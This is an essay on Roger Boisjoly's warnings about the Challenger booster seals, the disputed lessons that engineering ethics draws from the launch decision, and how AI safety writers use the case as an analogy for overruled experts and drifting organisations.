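# Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger disaster as a whistleblowing precedent for AI engineers

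## What did Boisjoly warn about, and how was he overruled?

Roger Boisjoly was a senior engineer at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the solid rocket boosters for NASA's Space Shuttle. On the night of 27 January 1986, he and his colleagues advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning because they feared that cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Their managers reversed the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died. The disaster is now a standard case in engineering ethics, and writers on AI safety use it as a precedent for engineers who think their employer is about to do something dangerous.

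Before the launch, Boisjoly dissented internally. He raised his objections with his managers and, on the last night, with NASA, the company's customer, in a meeting the company had asked for. People usually call him a whistleblower, which in the narrow sense means an insider who discloses a danger to someone outside the organisation, but he made his disclosures only after the accident.

Most of what is known about that night comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers), which questioned the main participants and reported in 1986. Boisjoly later wrote his own account, which is angrier than his testimony. He is the only source for some of its details.

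### The joint

Each shuttle had two boosters, and each booster motor consisted of four steel segments that crews stacked at the launch site in Florida. The joints between the segments were called field joints. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the booster programme. Boisjoly wrote in *Ethical Decisions* that he had worked on the boosters since 1980 and on their joints since 1981.

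In a field joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a U-shaped channel on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint and closed the gap between the steel surfaces. The outer, secondary ring was a backup for the inner, primary ring. Putty shielded both from the burning propellant. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the putty outward, compress the air behind it and force the primary ring into the gap.

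The same pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap. Thiokol's designers had expected the gap to narrow, until a 1977 test with a case full of pressurised water showed the joint opening. The Rogers Commission put the widening at up to 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary. The gap widened fastest 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and was fully open by 600 milliseconds. To keep the joint sealed, a ring that had been squashed in its groove for weeks had to spring back and follow the steel within that time. Rubber springs back more slowly when cold, and the Commission found that a compressed ring at 75 °F recovered its shape five times faster than one at 30 °F.

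Thiokol's engineers had divided the first 600 milliseconds into three windows. They sent this breakdown to Marshall in August 1985, and Boisjoly showed it again the night before the launch. According to the Rogers Commission, the engineers estimated that the backup ring would seal from 0 to 170 milliseconds if the primary ring failed, that its chances were reduced from 170 to 330, and that it had only a slight chance of holding from 330 to 600.

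The two rings were therefore not independent safeguards. The joint needed the secondary ring only if the primary sealed late, but by then hot gas would be eroding the primary while the secondary was losing contact with the steel. Cold slowed the primary and made the secondary less able to back it up, so cold alone could make both fail.

### The warnings of 1985

In January 1985 the shuttle Discovery flew with its seals at 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest so far. When Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters, he found that hot gas had leaked past the primary ring in two field joints before the ring sealed, which engineers call blow-by. The gas had blackened the grease between the rings along an arc of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in the other. Thiokol had known since 1981 that a jet of gas could eat into a ring that had already sealed, and thought it could calculate the worst case. Blow-by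 was more alarming because the ring was wearing away while it was still sealing, which Boisjoly described as a race between the two.

Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its engineers then ran a bench test in which they squeezed a ring between metal plates, drew the plates apart at roughly the speed of the opening joint, and timed how long the ring took to regain contact. At 100 °F it never lost contact. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. Joints had sealed on flights in mild weather, despite the 75 °F result, because gas pressure pushes the ring into place. The bench test left out that pressure, so it showed that cold slowed the ring's recovery but not the temperature at which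 a real joint would fail.

In June Thiokol took apart a different joint, in the nozzle of a booster that had flown in April, and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed and gas had begun to erode the secondary. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight, six times in a row before Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this kind of drift the normalization of deviance.

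On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would result in "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team to fix the seals, starting with the field joint. The passages that the Commission printed discuss the opening of the joint and the weakness of the backup ring but do not mention cold.

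Boisjoly had not always been among those alarmed by the joint design. Engineers at Marshall had objected to it since 1977, and in a June 1984 telephone conference that included Boisjoly, they told Thiokol that it had to change. The Thiokol engineers did not agree that a change was mandatory. NASA had reclassified the joint in December 1982 as one without a dependable backup, but managers at both organisations kept treating the second O-ring as a backup in nearly all conditions.

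Lund announced a seal task force in August 1985, the day after Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. In October Robert Ebeling, one of the team's supporters, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. Three days later Boisjoly wrote that even NASA thought the company was blocking its own team. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although no one had fixed it. The letter came from Allan McDonald, who seven weeks later argued harder than anyone at the launch site for a delay. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the case for closure, told the Commission he did so because he "was asked to do it."

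### The teleconference

High winds postponed Challenger's launch from 27 January to the following morning, and forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18 °F. On the afternoon of the 27th, Ebeling called Boisjoly and other engineers together, then telephoned McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center. McDonald obtained a forecast of about 26 °F for the planned launch time. He told the Rogers Commission that he asked for a recommended launch temperature and wanted engineering, not programme management, to make the decision. Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* reports that the engineers calculated the seals would be at about 29 °F (−2 °C). The seals had been more than 20 °F warmer on every previous shuttle flight.

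The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. The Commission listed 34 participants. Thiokol had faxed 14 hurriedly prepared charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings, thicken the grease and lengthen the time the primary ring needed to seal, perhaps pushing the joint out of the first window and into the second. He compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53 °F.

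That figure was the limit of past experience, and nobody had shown that seals failed below it. Lund told investigators that "we just don't know how much further we can go", and NASA's managers focused on this gap in the evidence. A flight in October 1985 had shown blow-by with its seals at 75 °F. Thiokol acknowledged in its own charts that four test motors had fired with seals at 47 to 52 °F and shown no blow-by. Another chart listed gas tests at 30 °F without a leak.

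The engineers could answer these objections, but not with numbers. Boisjoly had seen the soot from both flights and said that the cold flight had left far more of it and that it was blacker. McDonald discounted the test motors because crews had kept them in a building heated to about 70 °F until about six hours before firing, and had gone inside the motors to fill holes in the putty, which nobody did for a flight. Boisjoly said the gas tests used a solid block of metal that could not bend open as a joint does, and Mulloy agreed before the Commission that the tests had not used an actual joint.

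Someone then asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He testified that he couldn't because he "had no data to quantify it" and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He also said on the call that he had been trying to get more data since October. In his later paper, he says Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in Utah, gave him "a scolding look" for this, though no other witness in the Commission's account mentions the look.

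The flight record supported a better argument. The Rogers Commission noted that the managers compared only flights with seal damage, among which temperature seemed to make no difference. When the undamaged flights are included, 3 of the 20 flights at 66 °F or warmer had damage, compared with all 4 at 63 °F or colder. Whether the engineers should have made that comparison themselves is still disputed.

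George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53 °F, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, said he had understood the motor to be qualified from 40 to 90 °F. That range was inconsistent with a 53 °F limit, but it hardly supported a launch at 26 °F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. He told the Commission that the remark about April was out of context and that he had been asking whether the data supported a 53 °F limit. That was a fair question, and the engineers could not settle it. But in asking it, Mulloy assumed that the launch would go ahead unless they proved it was dangerous.

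Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Then he asked for five minutes off the line.

### The caucus

The caucus was meant to take five minutes but lasted about thirty. Boisjoly testified that Mason opened it by saying that a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, another seal engineer, walked up the table and sketched the joint again for the managers, but stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the blackened grease, then gave up too. He testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching before or after the caucus.

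Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. That remark, the most famous of the night, does not depend on Boisjoly alone. The Commission entered it in its chronology as fact, and when Rogers asked Lund how he had come to change his mind with his hat, Lund did not dispute it. He explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that on this night the roles had switched:

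> "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready"

He said he had not noticed the reversal of the burden of proof until days afterwards. Boisjoly had also told the Commission that the burden had been reversed, quoting a colleague, and Russell made the same claim in the Daily Herald's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster* (2026). The claim therefore comes from people on both sides of the caucus, including one who voted with the managers.

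Four executives made the final decision: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the company's space division. The Commission calls it a "final management review". Boisjoly's paper calls it a vote poll that excluded the engineers. Boisjoly also writes that Mason asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and that no one answered. That exchange is not in the testimony the Commission printed. Mason and Lund remembered an unemotional, rational discussion of facts that could be read more than one way, so someone had to make a judgment. Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Kilminster, at 91, told the Daily Herald that NASA had applied pressure but that he did not want to say its insistence had made him reverse himself.

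The managers argued that the rings had a safety margin, because tests had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, about three times the worst erosion on the cold flight of 1985. They also reasoned that if the primary ring did not seal, gas would reach the secondary before the joint had bent open. Boisjoly replies in his paper that the engineers doubted whether a cold ring would seat at all before the gas destroyed it, and had not been arguing about erosion. The margin was measured on rings that did seal, so it did not show whether a cold ring would seat in time. The argument about the secondary ring held only if the whole sequence stayed within the first 170 milliseconds, and no one had measured whether it would at 29 °F.

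Boisjoly's judgment of his managers grew harsher over time. He told the Commission that they had made "a very tough decision" under pressure, and that he would never deny management the right to weigh an engineer's advice and decide. The paper calls the caucus an "unethical decision-making forum" and one line of the launch rationale "actually a lie". His certainty about the outcome may also have grown. He wrote in his notebook that night that he sincerely hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe. In an unpublished memoir quoted by the Daily Herald, he tells his wife the same evening that "the idiots" have decided to launch Challenger to its destruction. The notebook entry is the safer guide to what he believed, because he wrote it at the time.

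### What NASA heard

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out the reasons for launching, conceding that the rings would be colder and harder, would take longer to seat and might let more gas past. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy and Hardy had not heard the caucus, and their impression was that Thiokol as a company now supported the launch. Russell told the Daily Herald that his biggest regret was not saying then that there was "a dissenting view here". Boisjoly also kept silent, and testified that he saw no point in trying anything more.

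During the caucus, McDonald had suggested waiting until the afternoon, when the air might reach 48 to 50 °F, but heard that NASA had already rejected this because of conditions at an overseas emergency landing site. NASA then asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald's memoir, as quoted by the Daily Herald, says that he told Mulloy he would not sign. Kilminster signed in Utah and had the page faxed. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway. McDonald kept objecting after the call, citing the seals, ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Earlier in the evening, he had weakened his own case by remarking that the backup ring sat in a good position to seal. He meant this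 as one consideration among several, but Hardy took it as support for launching.

Reinartz and Mulloy did not report the dispute to anyone above them in the chain of launch decisions. Early in the evening, Reinartz's deputy had suggested that he alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Reinartz told the Commission that he had made the decision not to. Near midnight, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the recovery ships but did not mention the seals. Mulloy defended this by saying that the matter belonged at his level and had been resolved there. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, who was outside the chain of launch decisions and did not pass the information on.

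Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. in air at 36 °F. The coldest part of the joint that failed was at 28 °F, give or take five degrees. Smoke puffed from the joint within 0.7 seconds of ignition. As the shuttle cleared the tower, Ebeling, watching beside Boisjoly in Utah, whispered that they had just dodged a bullet, because the company's propellant experts expected a leaking booster to explode at ignition. Flame appeared at about 58 seconds. The engineers had been right about the seal, but the failure unfolded differently than they expected. The Rogers Commission blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the size of the gap, the reuse of the steel cases and the behaviour of the putty.

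At the hearings, Rogers asked the launch director, the director of Kennedy, NASA's head of space flight and Aldrich whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected. Each said no. The Rogers Commission found that those who made the launch decision did not know about the seals' recent history, the first recommendation against launching below 53 °F, or the engineers' continued opposition after their managers reversed that recommendation. The Commission thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would have, though he was speaking in hindsight. The Commission did not accept Mason's account that NASA's comments had mattered little in the caucus. It concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

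## Why is the case taught in engineering ethics, and which of its lessons are disputed?

### How the case entered teaching

Boisjoly himself did much to bring the case into classrooms. In January 1987, nearly a year after the accident, he gave a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about his attempts to prevent it. Later that year he presented the same material as *Ethical Decisions*, a paper for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility in 1988. He spent his last years lecturing on workplace ethics and died in 2012.

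The Online Ethics Center, a library of teaching material for engineers and scientists, built an exercise on the MIT talk, *Roger Boisjoly – The Challenger Disaster*, so students who use it learn the case largely as Boisjoly told it. The exercise has seven stages, from the first leaks he found to the loss of the shuttle. After each stage, students weigh several possible responses and can read a discussion of each. The Center files the exercise under "Engineers and Scientists Behaving Well", and the last stage, *The Explosion of the Challenger*, ends with the verdict that Boisjoly "consistently took an ethical course of action".

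Other teaching material takes a wider view. *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* (1992), an instructor's guide from Texas A&M University, lists the joint's design, too little testing in the cold and poor communication within NASA among the causes. In *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, Russell Boisjoly, Ellen Foster Curtis and Eugene Mellican use the case to ask how far individuals remain responsible for what their organisation does. Most teachers still come back to the teleconference. *Space Shuttle Case Studies* (2014), a paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, gives it as the reason the case comes up so often. A lesson plan in *Engineers, Expertise, and Organizations* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA, uses the teleconference to ask whether Boisjoly should have done more.

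In 2025, as NASA prepared to send astronauts around the Moon, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who regretted his silence at the end of the call, toured the agency's centres with former colleagues to speak to staff about the case. According to the article *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster*, he urged managers to listen to the people closest to the hardware.

### The standard lesson

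Students usually learn from the case that public safety comes before an employer's interests and that managers may not overrule engineers on safety. One textbook treatment defends the second rule by dividing decisions between engineers and managers. Engineers should make decisions that need their technical expertise or fall under their professional standards, above all the duty to protect life. Managers should make decisions that concern the organisation's well-being, such as cost, schedule or customer relations, and do not force engineers to compromise those standards.

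By that test the launch decision belonged to the engineers. Lives depended on a technical question. The astronauts did not know about the seal problem, so they had not consented to the risk. Engineers prefer to change operating conditions in small steps, and this launch would be more than 20 °F colder than any before it. Thiokol wanted to keep its contract, but nobody has produced evidence that a delay would have threatened the company's survival.

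Jerald Mason, the executive who told Lund to put on his management hat, gave the Rogers Commission two reasons for treating the question as one for management. He said that the engineers were not going to be unanimous, and that nobody could calculate how long a cold ring would take to seal, so someone had to use judgment. The second reason is weak because a risk that engineers cannot quantify is still a technical one, and the managers had no better numbers. The first would matter more if it were true, because the rule gives no guidance when engineers disagree. But Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching, and Mason's evidence of disagreement seems to have come from conversations after the teleconference.

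The rule is also stricter than the one Boisjoly followed that night, when he accepted management's right to decide after hearing its engineers. Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, likewise said of his own boss, "You don't override your chain of command." Boisjoly adopted the stricter rule after the accident. His *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* endorses a 1967 article by the engineer Adolph Ackerman, who held that engineers cannot leave safety even to "literate and overloaded technical administrators". Ackerman wanted engineers to use normal channels first and, if those failed, any others they could find.

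### Did anyone knowingly gamble?

The case is usually taught as a story of engineers who saw a danger and managers who ignored it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with a similar view. In her reading, the Commission's report and the press had blamed "amorally calculating managers" who broke rules to launch on time. After ten years of research she published *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and in a later article she summed up its conclusion that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct".

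Her central idea, the normalization of deviance, is that conduct outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organisation, as she explained in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Her main example is the seals, and the Rogers Commission recorded how their erosion came to be accepted. The designers had expected no erosion, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. Engineers blamed a local flaw in the putty, and flights continued. After more erosion in February 1984, they calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring that sealed, and showed in a laboratory test that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. From then on they treated erosion below the limit as expected. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, pointed out that the margin was then only about five per cent, though later tests raised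 the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

In April 1985 a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted a loss of no more than 0.070. Engineers concluded that the ring had never sealed and that putty had hidden the fault during a leak check run at too low a pressure. They raised the test pressure, and flights continued. At each step they had a technical explanation, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that many shuttle parts had problems on every mission, so another problem with the seals was not alarming in itself.

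The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, had compared this reasoning to Russian roulette because NASA, after surviving one flight, lowered its standards a little for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She and Feynman describe the same pattern but disagree about whether the participants knew the danger, as a person playing Russian roulette does.

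Whether Vaughan is right depends on how honest the analysis was. The astronaut Sally Ride, another commissioner, asked Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, why he still trusted a model for the field joints when a similar one had failed so badly for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the low-pressure leak check explained the nozzle failure and that crews already checked the field joints at the higher pressure. His answer was specific and technical, which supports Vaughan, but this kind of explanation also allowed the overall judgment to stay the same after every new surprise.

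Vaughan also found that actions she had thought broke NASA's rules actually followed them. The waivers of the launch constraint, which the commissioners treated as reckless, were part of a formal procedure. This does not completely clear Marshall, because NASA's rules also required managers to report launch constraints to the level above, and the Commission found that officials there apparently did not know about this one. Information about temperature was also lost as reports moved up. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed the cold was reduced to a single chart for NASA's top-level review, and the review's report did not mention temperature.

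If Vaughan is right, replacing a few bad managers would not have prevented the next accident, because decent people in the same organisation would have gradually accepted the same risks. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports her. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept it as it had accepted seal damage. People are still responsible under her argument, but for different things. Mulloy later said in a documentary that he felt he was to blame but "felt no guilt".

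Boisjoly's account gives the managers less credit. He said at MIT that when tests supported his suspicion about the cold, "management insisted that this position be softened". In the Online Ethics Center's exercise, he writes that the managers asked for a caucus to re-evaluate the data but did not re-evaluate it. By his count, seven of the nine statements in their case for launching were reasons not to launch, one was neutral, and one, about the margin on erosion, was irrelevant.

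His criticism applies best to the final night, and Vaughan's explanation to the years before it. Boisjoly's own words support her account of those years. In his July 1985 memo, he wrote that everyone had mistakenly accepted flying "without fear of failure" while engineers worked on the joint. He also told the Rogers Commission that the backup ring's good chance of sealing in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". He too had accepted the damaged seals, as long as the weather stayed within past experience.

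Following the standard lesson, that managers should not overrule engineers, would have stopped the launch on 28 January 1986 but not the flights of the previous autumn, because Thiokol had formally advised that those were safe. Boisjoly seems to have understood how much it would take to change that advice. On the morning of the launch, he told two colleagues that he hoped the flight would be safe, but that he also hoped they would find the seals burned almost through, so that someone with authority would finally stop the flights.

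### Did the engineers' charts hide the danger?

Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about chart design, partly blames the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argues that they had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. Their charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights and left out the flights without damage, which are needed to test the theory. They also concentrated on blow-by, which left them open to the reply that a flight at 75 °F had blow-by too, even though the warm flight had no erosion and the cold one had a lot.

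Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have shown, a scatterplot of every flight with temperature along the bottom and a seal damage score up the side. The cold flight of January 1985 scored 11 and the warm flight of October 1985 scored 4. With such a chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

In a 2002 reply written with Boisjoly and two engineering students, Wade Robison, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, argues that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they did not have the data. They had calculated seal temperatures for only two past flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the others, along with much other information, but had received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because the rings warm and cool slowly. At the January 1985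 launch, the air was at 64 °F, but the rings were at about 53 °F after days of cold. According to Robison and colleagues, Tufte mixed air and ring temperatures on one axis.

They also think he measured the wrong thing. The engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal in time, and blow-by was the evidence for this. The warm flight had left only a light grey trace along 30 to 40 degrees of the joint, far less than the black grease from the cold one. A single damage score that also counts erosion and heating hides this difference. They admit that two flights are a weak basis for a trend, but argue that the evidence was still enough for engineers whose rule is to avoid unusual risks.

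Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this paper, and parts of it should be read with caution. Its history of the seals counts nine successful launches between the 1981 erosion and the next trouble in August 1984, but omits the February 1984 erosion that prompted Thiokol to file a problem report. It also claims that the engineers thought no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, and that they lost that argument with NASA in August 1985. Robert Ebeling did want to stop shipping motors, but he testified that he had not told the right people. The August briefing recommended that flights continue, and Boisjoly's testimony about his "comfort basis" also casts doubt on that claim.

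The reply does succeed on the missing temperatures, though. The Commission found that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link between O-ring damage and cold, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. Two organisations failed to do this over a year, so it is unfair to blame a few people preparing charts in an afternoon.

Tufte's confidence that a better chart would have stopped the launch is harder to justify. NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the history of seal erosion in August 1985. The Commission thought the briefing should have led to repairs before the next flight, but NASA kept flying. If Vaughan is right about how people at NASA had learned to interpret seal damage, another chart might not have changed their minds.

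### What could the flight record have shown?

Critics such as the engineer Mark Rossow warn that knowing how the launch ended makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Robison and colleagues make the same argument against Tufte, saying that it would be odd history to fault Caesar for not foreseeing Brutus. But the same argument can be used to defend the managers, who had no more data than the engineers.

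The Commission's count of earlier flights allows a test of how clear the warning was.

| Seal temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 °F or colder | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 66 °F or warmer | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| All flights | 7 | 17 | 24 |

Suppose temperature made no difference, so that the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24. The chance that the coldest flight was one of them is 7 in 24. If it was, six damaged flights remain among the other 23, so the chance for the next coldest is 6 in 23, then 5 in 22 and 4 in 21. Multiplying these gives the chance that all four cold flights had damage:

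7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 35/10,626, or about 1 in 304.

The 1 in 304 figure overstates the evidence for delay, because the Commission put its dividing line at 65 °F after seeing where the damage fell. No other line would have separated the flights so neatly. A line just above the coldest flight, for example, would have had one damaged flight out of one below it, which would happen by chance 7 times in 24. With 24 flights there are at most 23 places to draw a line, so a deliberately pessimistic correction multiplies 1 in 304 by 23, giving about 1 in 13. The true figure lies between 1 in 304 and 1 in 13, because neighbouring lines split the flights in nearly the same way.

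The result also depends on which joints are counted. The Commission's total seems to cover only field joints, since the same chapter reports damage to nozzle joints on flights in April and November 1985, both in warm weather. Adding those two flights makes nine damaged flights out of 24, and the chance rises to 126 in 10,626, or about 1 in 84. Leaving them out is reasonable because the nozzle joint had a different design with a safer backup ring, but this is another choice that an analyst would now make knowing which joint failed.

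However, besides the pattern, the engineers had a physical reason to expect trouble from cold and a bench test that showed cold rubber recovering more slowly. Even the pessimistic figure would have been a reason to wait a day.

The link between cold and seal damage was much harder to see on the night before the launch. The engineers lacked most of the temperatures, and the damage had other possible causes. The putty had changed during the programme and behaved differently in humid air. Crews had also raised the pressure of the leak check, which the engineers expected to cause more blow-by and erosion, so the increased damage in later flights could have come from the leak check as easily as from the weather. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. A complete table would have shown that cold made seal damage more likely, but not whether a joint would fail at 29 °F, more than 20 degrees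 below the coldest flight in the table.

### The burden of proof

Even if everyone on the call had agreed that nobody knew how the joint would behave at 29 °F, the launch decision would still have depended on who had the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that the boosters were ready, so missing data meant no launch. Lund and Boisjoly both testified that the burden had shifted to the engineers, who now had to show that the boosters would fail. Under that standard, the launch would go ahead if the data were missing.

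The engineers could never have met the second standard, as Feynman told Boisjoly at the hearings. Five of the six field joints on Challenger's boosters held, so a claim that all the joints would fail in the cold would have been wrong. The engineers could show that the risk had gone up by an unknown amount, and under the normal rule that would have been enough. They would not have needed to defend 53 °F as the exact limit, the point on which NASA's managers had pressed them hardest.

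Some participants deny that the burden of proof shifted. Robison and colleagues note that Russell once described the call as "very much like a Flight Readiness Review", NASA's standard check before a launch, although by 2026 he was convinced that the burden "had been flipped". George Hardy of Marshall said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison and colleagues answer that the launch would be below the motor's 40 °F certification limit. It is hard to see how anyone could call the boosters ready at 26 °F without assuming that they would work unless someone proved otherwise. That answer is persuasive, even if Hardy was sincere.

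This criticism of the decision holds however the other disputes about the case are settled. It does not assume bad faith, since Lund helped to reverse the burden of proof without noticing. It also does not depend on a chart the engineers could not have drawn, and it would have been just as sound if Challenger had landed safely.

The principle that people who want to launch should have to prove it is safe has a limit, as Vaughan's history of the seals shows. They formally bore that burden on every flight of 1985. Thiokol certified the boosters each time and NASA accepted the proof, but by then both organisations had grown used to asking for less proof.

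## How do AI safety writers use Challenger, and where does the comparison fail?

AI safety writers draw two arguments from Challenger. Some liken researchers who warn about advanced AI to Boisjoly, whose managers overruled him on a question he understood better than they did. Others liken AI companies to NASA and Thiokol, which had slowly grown used to a danger. Evidence for one argument lends little support to the other, because a company that defers to its experts on every decision can still grow used to a danger if the experts do, as Thiokol's did in 1985.

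### Overruled experts

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price tells Boisjoly's story to defend people who fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

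Checklists written after earlier accidents cover familiar hazards, and Price offers rules of thumb for new ones. Decision-makers should listen to the experts, as far as they can identify them. They should expect unwelcome news, since delivering it is an expert's job, and treat their own scorn for the expert as a danger sign. They should also ignore attacks on the expert's character or motives by people whose interests the warning threatens, unless the attacks bear on whether the advice is credible. The example of how not to listen is George Hardy of NASA, who said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation.

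He compares two figures to ask how safe is safe enough. NASA's managers gave the Rogers Commission a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. At 1 in 100 per launch, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it is about 1 in 4,000. A single loss isn't enough to establish the true probability, but this one fits the engineers' figure far better.

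For AI, Price suggests a stricter limit taken from commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. This limit is hard to apply because AI development has no agreed unit equivalent to a flight, so it could apply per model, per company or per year. Price calls the figure a very crude upper bound, and his argument depends only on the weaker claim that the acceptable risk is far below the risk many experts estimate.

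He concedes that the cases differ, first because AI puts eight billion people at risk rather than a crew of seven. NASA also had institutions with the authority to assess the engineers' advice, though they failed, while AI had none when he wrote. Finally, he says Boisjoly's expertise was unusually clear because Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted. This is wrong about Boisjoly, who began working on the boosters in 1980, three years after a test had shown that the joint opened under pressure. Boisjoly's authority came from inspecting used seals and testing new ones. An AI researcher who tests a model without having built it could have the same kind of authority.

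One objection to the comparison is that Thiokol's engineers had objective probabilities and people who worry about AI do not. Price replies that this is a difference of degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials on the seals. Boisjoly admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern, so Price is right about the numbers. But Boisjoly could cite blackened grease and a bench test, and warnings about AI vary widely in whether similar evidence supports them.

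Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He admits that major figures take both sides, but he thinks the people who dismiss the warning need a much stronger case, because wrongly dismissing it could do far more harm than a false alarm.

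This is a good argument for investigating the risk, which is all he asks of *Nature*, but it does not show that anyone should stop building AI. Boisjoly wanted NASA to wait for warmer weather, perhaps only until the afternoon, so almost any serious doubt justified the delay. Stopping AI development would require a far greater sacrifice, with no obvious end date, and people can agree that a risk deserves attention but disagree about how much to give up to avoid it.

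### Drifting organisations

By 2023 AI safety writers were also using Challenger to argue that a catastrophe can happen without a race. They pointed out that the contest with the Soviet Union had faded by 1986, yet skilled people with good intentions still lost a shuttle. The example is weaker than it looks because NASA was trying to keep to a launch schedule and Thiokol wanted to please NASA, its customer.

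Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the organisational argument at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They build on Diane Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance and draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They argue that all four are at work in AI companies.

The comparison starts with production pressure, which makes safety work look like a source of delay. AI companies face this pressure because they compete with each other and the United States competes with China. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted onto people who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. However, NASA reversed an established rule that a launch had to be shown to be safe, and the paper identifies no earlier period when AI companies had to prove a model safe before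 releasing it. It supports the claim mainly with general works on AI races, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, rather than records of particular release decisions.

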